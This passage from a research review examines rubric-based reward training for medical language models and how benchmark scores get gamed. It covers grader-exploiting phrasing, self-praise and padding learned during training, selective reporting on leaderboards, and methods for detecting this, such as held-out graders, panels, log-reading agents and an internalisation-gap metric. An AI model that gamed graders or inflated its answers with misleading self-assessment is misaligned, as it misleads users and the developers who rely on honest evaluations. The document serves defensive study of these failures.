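*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) built a training reward from HealthBench's criteria. The team at Optum AI took the criteria for tasks involving health data, such as laboratory results and clinical notes, grouped those with similar meanings and condensed them into 29 general criteria. One is that an answer should not invent clinical information that the user did not report. For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average, and a grader checks the answer against them.

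Models trained this way did about as well on unseen health-data conversations as models trained on the physicians' original criteria. Yang and colleagues regard the physicians' criteria as an independent standard because the reward did not use them directly. But the 29 criteria are a summary of HealthBench's criteria, so the test is only partly independent. Better evidence comes from CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 clinical scenarios with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness. The models trained on the 29 criteria also beat the alternatives on CSEDB, although the team trained each version only once.

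The same criteria can raise a score without any training. GPT-5 scored 59.7 on the health-data conversations when its prompt contained the relevant criteria and 48.6 when it contained all 29. The model's medical knowledge was the same both times. Some of this gain could be real, since a reminder not to invent laboratory values may well make an answer safer. But the 11-point difference shows how much a score can depend on telling the model how its answers will be graded.

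*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the benchmark, using example rubrics to generate new ones for training. Lyu and colleagues warn that this can lead to overfitting, meaning that a model improves more on the benchmark than on other medical questions. *InfiMed-ORBIT* reports that about 2,000 training examples raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 7 to about 27 on HealthBench Hard. Lyu and colleagues reached 27.2 with the same model, using rubrics derived from physicians' revisions. Developers therefore don't need benchmark-derived rubrics to reach this score, but we can't tell from the similar scores whether the two trained models would do equally well on other medical questions.

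Training on the physicians' exact criteria may not help much either. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment on HealthBench questions, a model trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8, and one trained on rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9.

### Training with the benchmark's grader

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes models trained on 2,000 HealthBench conversations, with another 500 for validation and 2,500 for testing. GPT-4.1 supplied the training rewards and is also HealthBench's usual grader, so a higher test score could mean better answers or answers that exploit GPT-4.1's mistakes. The researchers checked for one common shortcut and found almost no correlation between an answer's length and its score.

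Different grader models can have the same weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as their training grader after comparing several models' verdicts with GPT-4.1's on 11,446 criteria. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of them, and a much larger Qwen model agreed on 87.9%. This is a sensible way to find a cheap substitute, but it favours graders that share GPT-4.1's errors, because it counts agreement as accuracy even where GPT-4.1 is wrong. A policy that learns to exploit those shared errors in training would also gain points on the benchmark.

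### Choosing among many versions

*RubricHub* shows how many decisions can depend on one benchmark. Its developers, led by a team at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, compared four graders for use in training, and the resulting models scored between 60.3 and 66.4 on HealthBench. Four ways of writing the rubrics gave scores between 60.9 and 66.2. The developers also tested whether to include criteria with negative points, and how many sampled answers to choose from when selecting examples for the model to imitate.

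The team reports these comparisons and did not always choose the highest-scoring option. It rejected the grader with the highest HealthBench result, Qwen3-235B, as too slow. Most of the choices also improved scores on LLMEval-Med, a separate medical benchmark. Luck can explain only a small part of the final result. If the scores of equally good versions had a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten would score about 1.5 points above average, whereas the final model scored 22.6 points more than the official chat version of the same model.

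A greater danger is that developers choose features whose drawbacks barely affect the benchmark score. The RubricHub team used only positive points because training without penalties gave a HealthBench score of 66.2, compared with 63.2 when penalties were included. The team attributes the lower score to the grader's poor accuracy on negative criteria, which is a reasonable explanation. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on RubricHub's positive-only rubrics, it made many more false claims. Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that restoring the penalties might not have prevented this. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2, with and without their "pitfall" criteria, so a developer guided by that score would have no reason to keep them.

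Developers can also choose which checkpoint to report. When Lyu and colleagues studied the effect of adding training questions, they reported the checkpoint with the best HealthBench Hard score for each amount of data. Selecting checkpoints on the test itself favors every version, but it probably affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between versions.

The scoring formula offers another choice. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a training reward that gives credit for each penalty an answer avoids:

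$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i-\sum_{i:w_i<0}w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Here $w_i$ is a criterion's points and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it. With this formula, the infant-fever answer that includes a drug dose scores 18/31, or 0.58, instead of 0.43. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated their HealthBench results with both the original formula and a similar one, and the scores with credit for avoided penalties were always higher. Researchers have good reasons to use such formulas in training or analysis, but readers can't compare the results with ordinary HealthBench scores.

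### Rubric-trained medical models

The table compares five projects that trained medical models on rubrics and reported HealthBench scores. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baichuan. "Standard" means the developers used HealthBench's official scoring procedure, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Project and model | Training data | Training grader | HealthBench grader | HealthBench result | Test outside HealthBench |
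|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 20,000 medical questions with rubrics by GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Up to 31% above training without a rubric, in relative terms | None for the medical model |
| *Baichuan-M2*, 32B | Questions based on patient records, medical literature and invented scenarios, with rubrics by a trained generator | A language model | Not named with the results | 34.7 on Hard | Comparison in Chinese clinical settings |
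| *RubricHub*, Qwen3-14B | About 30,000 medical questions with rubrics by several models | GPT-OSS-120B | Standard | 22.8 to 69.3 | LLMEval-Med, 50.3 to 83.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and 32B | HealthBench's health-data conversations with 29 condensed criteria | A language model | GPT-4.1 | About equal to training on the physicians' criteria | CSEDB, best of the rewards compared |
| Lyu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | 23,906 medical questions with rubrics based on physician-approved principles | Qwen3-32B | Standard | 15.0 to 33.4 on Hard | LLMEval-Med and Arena-Hard, both improved |

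Nothing in the table shows that any of these developers gamed HealthBench. The size of a gain also depends on the model it is measured from. RubricHub's 46.5-point gain is measured from a base model that had not been trained to act as a chat assistant. The official chat version of that model scored 46.7, so about half of the gain may come from learning to answer as an assistant.

Gains on LLMEval-Med make it less likely that a model learned only what HealthBench rewards. Lyu and colleagues' larger model improved by 12.8 points on safety and ethics, 5.7 on language understanding and 4.9 on reasoning. But like HealthBench, LLMEval-Med relies on expert checklists and a language-model grader, so it may reward some of the same flaws. Its scores also vary between papers. Baichuan-M2 scored 79.3 in *RubricHub* and about 64 on each of the three parts that Lyu and colleagues tested.

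Baichuan's reports come closest to a developer's firsthand account of the problem. *Baichuan-M2* reports that after training on rubrics, answers tended to "cover everything", so the company added a reward for shorter answers that applied only when rubric scores were already high. It checked the change on a sample of HealthBench conversations and found that answers got shorter while scores kept rising. With the next model, Baichuan observed that once answers met the common criteria, further training brought small gains by adding rarer clinical details, which made false statements more likely. It added a system that checks individual claims against medical sources. The new model scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, nearly ten points more than its predecessor, and Baichuan also tested it on its own benchmarks for false statements and simulated consultations.

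Separate training data and a separate grader don't guarantee a real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-grader model had both, and rubric-free judges still slightly preferred the untrained model.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting involves a general chatbot on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's vote-based ranking. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released model. The released model later ranked around 32nd.

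LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the high-scoring model was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. Meta said it experiments with many custom versions and denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test sets.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. In their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they argued that a few large companies could test many versions and reveal only the best result, and that those companies received far more Arena data than others did. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

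LMArena disputed the paper's simulations and some of its figures. It said it publishes scores only for models that providers release, and that new votes after a release correct for a lucky early score. It also objected that Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, is a different test from the Arena. New votes do correct for luck, but if a company tests 27 versions and releases the one whose style voters like most, later voters will still favor that style, whether or not the answers are more accurate.

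Selective reporting would be harder to discover on HealthBench than on LMArena. LMArena had records of the private tests because they took place on its site. Developers run HealthBench on their own computers, so outsiders cannot know how many versions were tried unless the developers publish the number. The LMArena episode is not evidence about how medical developers behave.

### Shortcuts on medical exams

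Multiple-choice medical exams don't need a grader that interprets free text, but models can still use shortcuts. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that had worked out the answer from the medical facts should have been able to reject the remaining options.

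All six models did worse when "none of the other answers" replaced the correct option. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3. The models may have relied on recognising a familiar answer. However, the new option is also unusual and requires ruling out every alternative, and the study did not test whether doctors would find the changed questions harder too.

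Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions that normally come with a scan or photograph. GPT-5's accuracy on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from about 81% to 68%. A doctor could also answer some questions from the written description alone, so the team also selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got about 38% of these right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have memorized published cases or learned that some diagnoses are correct more often than others.

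A rubric benchmark could use a similar test by changing the feverish child's age from three weeks to three years. If the child were otherwise well, going straight to an emergency department would usually no longer be the right advice. A model that had only learned to pair "fever" with "emergency department" would still give that advice instead of changing its answer to fit the new case.

### The case for training towards a benchmark

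Developers can reasonably reply that a benchmark is supposed to guide their work. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria to describe what a good answer needs, and some of the criteria cover serious failures. If a developer finds that a model does not recommend hospital care for feverish newborns and trains it to do so, patients benefit, even if the developer found the problem through HealthBench and announces the higher score.

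Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence that the knowledge physicians add to the criteria carries over to other tests. They trained the same small model either on rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 or on versions revised by physicians. The physicians corrected errors, clarified vague criteria and added missing ones, and a second physician had to approve each rubric.

| Test | Untrained | Drafted rubrics | Physician-revised rubrics |
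|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

The revisions improved four of the five scores, including reasoning, which the drafts had not affected. These gains would be surprising if training had taught the model only to satisfy HealthBench's grader. But the lower safety score is a reason for caution, as is the team's conclusion that the method mainly makes answers more helpful and safer without consistently improving reasoning.

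The defence is much stronger for a criterion such as sending the newborn to hospital than for one such as asking about feeding, and the total score does not distinguish between them. New questions with new physician-written criteria would better test whether the repair carries over, and they need not be expensive. Lyu and colleagues paid 111 physicians a total of about $15,200 to compare answers and revise the rubrics for 7,034 questions, about $2.16 per question. At that rate, reviewing 500 private test questions would cost about $1,100.

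## Held-out graders and other tests for gaming

New private questions show whether a model has learned more than the answers to the old ones, but they can't show whether it has learned to exploit one grader's mistakes, because the same grader may score the new answers and make the same mistakes. Testing for that requires a held-out grader, one that wasn't used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Both graders score the same answers, and the developer checks how much of the gain measured by the original grader also appears in the held-out grader's scores.

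### What to keep apart

A held-out grader can miss gaming if it resembles the training grader. For example, if the training grader accepts "dosing always depends on age" as a question about the baby's age, a second model from the same company may accept it too, because it may have learned from similar data. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the grader from the same family as the training grader measured a much smaller loss of appropriateness than graders from other companies did.

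Grading instructions can also cause errors that any model would make. Mahmoud and colleagues told both the training grader and the panel that if a criterion uses "such as" or "including", the answer need not contain every example that follows. A reply that names one warning sign can therefore satisfy a criterion that lists four, whichever model grades it. The layout of the prompt seems to matter less. When graders marked each medical criterion separately instead of reading the whole rubric at once, their agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

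The criteria and the questions should be held out too. A held-out grader that uses the original checklist will still give points for "How is the baby feeding?", and a test that uses only training questions can't distinguish knowledge from memorization. The table shows what a developer can learn by changing one thing at a time.

| What changes | Fault it can reveal | Fault it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
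| The grader | Credit that only the training grader gives | Mistakes that both graders make, and flaws in the checklist |
| The criteria | Gains that depend on one checklist | Habits that most checklists reward, such as covering everything |
| The questions | Memorised answers | Anything the grader or the checklist gets wrong on every question |
| No rubric at all | Padding, errors and omissions that no criterion mentions | Errors the judge doesn't notice, and the judge's own tastes |

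Changing only the grader, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, is the right way to find a cause, but it is better to change all four for a final test of quality.

### Comparing the two score curves

Both graders should score the same saved answers at regular checkpoints. The developer then compares gains rather than raw scores, because a strict grader gives lower scores throughout, which does no harm. If the training score rises from 0.30 to 0.70 and the held-out score from 0.25 to 0.42, the gains are 0.40 and 0.17.

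Random errors can't explain this difference, because they make the measured gain smaller than the real one. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, a held-out grader that accepts 5% of unmet criteria and rejects 10% of met ones shows 85% of the real improvement, so a measured gain of 0.17 points to a real gain of 0.20. Random errors in the training grader would have put its measured gain below 0.20, but it was twice that, most likely because the policy had learned to trigger some of the grader's errors.

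A small decline late in training is harder to establish. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score fell only about 0.02 from its peak. If we assume that the change in score between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, 300 questions give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.028. The developer would need about 600 questions to distinguish a drop of 0.02 from chance.

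| Pattern | Most likely meaning | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The training score and the held-out score both rise | The answers meet more of the criteria | The graders may share a mistake, or the criteria may reward the wrong things |
| Only the training score rises | The policy is exploiting the training grader's mistakes | The held-out grader may be too noisy to register a small real gain |
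| The rubric score rises with both graders, but rubric-free preference falls | The checklist rewards things that make answers worse, or doesn't penalise them | The rubric-free judge may dislike long answers that readers would value |

A single run can show more than one of these patterns. In the weak-grader medical run, comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a modest real gain but missed the better model in between.

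### A model graded by its own copy

Some developers use almost the same model as policy and grader. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans, using rubrics that another model had drawn from published papers. Only the grader had access to the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. The team used Claude 4 Sonnet as a held-out grader on a separate set of research goals.

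The self-graded score kept rising, and Claude's score rose with it until about step 120, when the two began to diverge. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the copy's scores. The team therefore used the checkpoint from step 100 for its main results.

Claude's grades also indicated that the plans were becoming less efficient in cost and effort, although the copy's grades indicated the opposite. Machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, and their judgments were consistent with Claude's. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons overall, but in only 36.4% when asked which plan was more feasible and had fewer unnecessary steps.

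Self-graded gains can therefore carry over to stronger graders and to people, at least if training stops early enough. The evidence from medicine is weaker. Goel and colleagues also trained a model on goals from medical papers but tested it only with a jury of three language models. The jury's scores rose across machine learning, medicine and a mixture of other sciences, by 10–15% in relative terms according to the results section and by 12–22% according to the abstract. The medical model wrote research plans rather than advice to patients, and no physician judged the plans.

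The jury also agreed only loosely with the experts on individual machine-learning plans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 between its majority verdict and theirs (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Verdicts this noisy can reveal an average difference over hundreds of plans, but they can't reliably identify which plans got worse.

### Panels and their voting rules

A panel of graders reduces the influence of any one model's mistakes, and its voting rule determines which mistakes remain. Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of criteria, independently. A majority vote is then wrong on 2.8% of criteria. If the panel instead marks a criterion as unmet only when all three models do, it wrongly marks 0.1% of met criteria as unmet, but it also marks 27% of unmet criteria as met.

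Requiring unanimity therefore undercounts undeserved credit, but nearly every case it counts is real. Mahmoud and colleagues required it for the exploitation rate, but used majority votes to compare candidate training graders, where errors in both directions matter. Requiring unanimity also discards evidence, since only 255 of the 500 questions had unanimous verdicts from the panel both with and without a rubric. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 76.5% of those 255, a larger share than under majority voting, so the reversal doesn't depend on the voting rule.

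The team compared the panel's verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, all on criteria with positive points. The answers came from two older OpenAI models. The table gives macro-F1, the average of one score for met criteria and one for unmet criteria. Each score combines how completely and how precisely a grader identifies those criteria. A perfect match would score 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
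|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's members score between 79.4 and 81.3, which Mahmoud and colleagues describe as within the range of agreement between human graders. But the panel's unanimous verdict does no better than its members, and the strong training grader does about as well as any of them, so by this measure the panel provides a second opinion but not a more accurate one.

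Its members may also share many of their mistakes. On the training criteria, each member agreed with the other two on 95–97% of items. If each model erred independently on one criterion in five, then when two agreed, the third would agree with them only about 76% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of criteria differ and macro-F1 is not an error rate. The experts may also have made mistakes that all three models avoided. Still, three models that agree this often provide much less than three independent opinions.

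The panel isn't fully separate from the training graders either, since OpenAI made GPT-5.4 as well as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. If GPT-5.4 shared a weakness with the training grader, that alone would keep the resulting undeserved credit out of the exploitation rate. Recalculating the rate with only Gemini and Claude would be an easy way to check for this.

### What model graders see and miss

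*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from the Mayo Clinic, found that models' judgements match physicians' most closely on objective matters such as factual accuracy. The review covers VeriFact, a system that checks statements about a patient's hospital stay against the patient's record. In its best configuration, VeriFact matched the clinicians' verdict on 92.7% of sentences. Clinicians agreed with one another on 66.6% to 88.5% of statements, depending on the type of text.

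VeriFact can look facts up, but a judge reading a reply to a worried parent has only the reply and its own medical knowledge. Diekmann and colleagues tested judges under that limitation in another study in the review. They had five open models rate 1,080 answers to patients' questions and compared the ratings with those of three experts.

| What the models judged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
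| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95.4% |
| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of possible harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

The highest figures probably overstate how well the models judged these answers, because serious faults were rare and a judge that approved everything would also have scored well. In a separate test, however, the models caught almost all of 35 plausible but false answers.

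The low score for missing content matters more for detecting gaming, because a rubric-free judge has to catch replies such as one that explains newborn fever well but never mentions the hospital. A rubric makes such an omission easier to catch because it lists what to look for. Rubric-free judges may therefore notice padding and false statements more reliably than omissions, which is a reason to use both methods. The five models had roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and current frontier models may do better.

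Results on panels of model judges conflict. Genovese and colleagues describe one study in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 alone did on general questions. In another, on summaries of patient records, single judges that reasoned step by step beat panels. Their review also describes an experiment in which a GPT-4 judge consistently scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even where people preferred the human version. If models from different companies share a bias toward machine-written text, adding more of them to a panel won't remove it.

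### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a test that needs no grader. It relies on the policy's own probabilities and on the fact that a model can write a much better-scoring answer when it sees the checklist. At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 questions together with their rubrics and writes ten answers to each. The team then calculates how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubrics. The self-internalisation gap is

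$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the $j$-th answer to question $i$, $N$ is 300 and $K$ is 10. The two $\ell$ terms are the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), first given only the question and then given both the question and the rubric. The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely in the setting that produced them. Apart from the length adjustment, it is an estimate of the negative KL divergence between the two settings.

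Suppose the policy writes "a temperature of 38 °C or more is a fever at this age" after reading a criterion about the threshold. If the tokens in that sentence have a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is $\log 0.45-\log 0.60$, or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55 and leaves the other at 0.60, the gap shrinks to −0.09, because the policy has become more likely to state the threshold without seeing the rubric.

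This test works only if the rubric-guided answers are good and stay good. Judged by the panel, even the untrained medical model earned 75% of the points when given the rubric, more than any trained checkpoint earned without it. In the weak-grader run, the guided answers stayed between 75% and 83% throughout. So when the gap closes, the policy's ordinary answers are becoming more like a fairly stable standard. If the policy instead learns phrasing that only a weak grader credits, there is no reason to expect its ordinary answers to keep moving towards that standard.

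Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97, but any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, while the training score always peaked at or near the end.

A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. The team checked this on the medical runs with the weak grader at three model sizes. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training score's peak, so the signal worked but its benefit was small in these runs.

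Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers grew most in the weak-grader runs, where the gap stalled. A more serious limit is that the gap can't show whether the rubric is any good, because the answers used as the standard were written to satisfy it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, although rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. The test also requires the policy's probabilities, so outsiders usually can't run it on a commercial model.

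### Reading the training log

Another approach is to look for gaming in the answers a policy wrote during training. In the CHERRL experiments, the researchers planted a bonus for a chosen feature, so they knew roughly when each shortcut took hold. Wang and colleagues used six of those runs to test a language-model agent that reads training logs. The agent sees the step number, question, answer, rubric and total score, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can sample answers from any step, compute statistics and record its hypotheses. It either names a step at which gaming began and gives its evidence, or finishes without an alert.

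The table compares the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent that runs on the same Qwen model and reads the same logs, and with a fixed monitor. The monitor reads three answers and their reasoning, but not the scores, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The reference range spans the onset steps given by the team's different thresholds.

| Training set and feature | Reference range | Detection agent | Claude Code with Qwen | Fixed monitor |
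|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | 91 | no alert |
| HealthBench, wording | 91–95 | 86 | 96 | no alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | 474 | no alert |
| VerInstruct, wording | 115–161 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The agent's estimate falls inside the range in four runs and is five or six steps early in the other two. Each run of the agent cost about five cents. The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs, perhaps because a friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in many answers.

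These results don't include a false-alarm rate, because every run in the test was gamed. The evaluation left out CHERRL's runs with no bonus and the two runs in which the planted shortcut never took hold. False alarms could easily be a problem. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the researchers found at least a weak form of self-praise in 90% of the high-scoring answers they read from shortly before the onset, so an agent that raised an alarm at the first such sentence would have been much too early.

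The agent was less accurate about causes than about dates. In the HealthBench wording run, it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but labelled the problem as growing length. A developer who acted on that label might have added a length penalty and left the phrase in place. Each run contained only one large planted bias, and several small ones might be harder to spot.

The agent's results depend heavily on how it searches. In the successful runs the team examined closely, it compared answers across the whole training run, found a candidate shortcut and narrowed down the steps where that shortcut became common. In an early trial with a different model, it looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116. People who audit a training log by hand could also date the onset too late if they read only the latest answers.

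### Why held-out graders wear out

A grader is no longer held out once its scores guide development decisions. Goel and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet during development to choose the checkpoint and to compare training methods, including whether to drop the KL penalty. Claude was then one of the three graders on the final jury. Its final scores are not independent, because the team had already used its earlier scores to select the checkpoint and methods. The paper reports each juror's scores separately, so readers can exclude Claude's.

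A held-out set of questions becomes less reliable as a test when it is reused. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues showed how quickly this can happen, using data with random labels that nothing could predict. An analyst kept only the variables that seemed to predict the labels in both the training data and the held-out data. The resulting model appeared to do much better than chance on both, although it had learned nothing. Each time the analyst consulted the held-out data, the choice of variables became slightly more fitted to its random noise.

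Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult held-out data while revealing less of it. For a rubric benchmark, a developer would have a working set of questions and a reserve set that only a program could access. Suppose a new version scores 52.0 on the working set and 51.4 on the reserve. The difference is below a preset threshold, so the program reports 52.0 again, and the developer learns almost nothing about the reserve questions. If the next version scores 58 on the working set and 52 on the reserve, the program reports roughly 52, with some random noise added, and counts this as one of a limited number of warnings. The program also adds noise to the threshold. The developer can then make very many queries, provided that few of them trigger warnings, but the mathematical guarantees are weak for a reserve of only a few hundred questions.

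Repeatedly choosing versions by one grader's scores also makes those scores less reliable, and testing on fresh questions doesn't prevent this. If Claude slightly favours reassuring endings, a version chosen because of those endings will still score well when Claude grades its answers to fresh questions. Only a different grader, or a person, can reveal the preference.

The developer of a medical model might set aside 1,000 private questions whose criteria have never appeared in a paper or a public repository, and use 400 of them to monitor training. A held-out grader from a different company than the training grader would score the answers. Before training starts, the developer would decide how often to run this check and what result would stop training, and afterwards would report how many times the check was run. A check that returns only "still improving" or "not improving" stays reliable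 for longer than one that returns exact scores for every criterion.

The other 600 questions are for a single final test, with new criteria and a grader that no one on the project has used before. The developer stops changing the model, runs the test once and publishes the result whatever it is. If the result is bad and training resumes, those questions become part of the monitoring set, and the next version needs a new final test. Goel and colleagues likewise ran their human study once, after they had finished developing the model.

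## Rubrics and training methods that are harder to game

Developers can use held-out tests to detect that a model has gamed its reward, but preventing it requires changing how the model is trained. Stronger training graders, length adjustments, KL penalties and ProRubric's blocks each address part of the problem. Other methods rewrite the criteria, change how they combine into a score, or remove the grader from training.

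### Criteria against known tricks

The most direct remedy is to write a criterion against each trick as it appears. He and colleagues saw their model begin to praise its own answers, so they added a fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric to penalise the faults they had seen.

Such a list always lags behind the model, because somebody has to notice a trick before writing a criterion against it, and by then the model may have learned a different one. Suppose a developer deducts points for sentences like "This answer covers all the urgent warning signs." The model could instead put the heading "Complete warning signs" above a list of two signs, which doesn't praise the answer but might still mislead the grader. The model can also exploit general criteria. Huang and colleagues' rubric-trained model wrote lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can lead a grader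 to decide that the answer meets a criterion on relevance.

Fixed criteria can work better against a fault that stays the same, such as padding. The scope criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* helped, though Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria hardly helped.

### Writing new criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria to the rubric as the model trains. At each training step, the current policy and a control model each answer the same question eight times. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into criteria with positive weights. It is also instructed to watch for answers that exploit loopholes. After merging duplicates, it adds about eight criteria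 to the human-written ones, and GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on all of them.

The argument for doing this is that missing criteria distort training in proportion to their weight. If $g_U$ is the training update that the true reward would give and $g_R$ the update from the incomplete rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit on the error. The argument assumes that the added criterion really belongs in the rubric.

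The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday questions and, separately, on science and mathematics questions. The table gives percentages. GPQA-Diamond is the multiple-choice science test, and its column shows results for the models trained on science and mathematics.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
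| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With new criteria, untrained model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With new criteria, previous step as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone. Most of that advantage disappears once the benchmark corrects for length, and one of the two versions then scores about the same as the human-written rubrics (30.4 against 30.3). GPT-4.1 judged Arena-Hard and may share weaknesses with GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more independent judge, also preferred the new method on the team's own everyday questions, where the win rate against the untrained model rose from 62.2% to about 68%. GPQA needs no judge, but the 1.9-point gain there amounts to only about four of its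 198 questions.

None of these tests involved medicine. When Ryu and colleagues tried a method of this kind on medical questions, the trained model still lost to the untrained one in most comparisons judged without a rubric.

o3-mini may also write bad criteria. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about making a chemical from glyoxal, but several of the new criteria concern protecting human neurons. This may be only a mistake in the figure, but no expert checks the criteria before the model trains on them. *AMARIS* (2026) limits the damage by dividing the rubric into anchor criteria, which never change, and adaptive ones, which a language model revises during training. In medicine, the instruction to take a feverish newborn to hospital would be an obvious anchor.

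### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Which missing criteria matter most? Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that they are the ones that separate the best answers from one another. Rank the starting model's answers by rubric score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $q(u)$ be the true quality rank of the answer with score rank $u$. After ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the average quality is

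$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

The exponential gives high-scoring answers far more influence. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63% of the result and the bottom half for less than 1%. Ranking two poor answers in the wrong order therefore does little harm if both score low. But the weight depends on the score, not the answer's quality, so a dangerous answer with an inflated score does a lot of harm.

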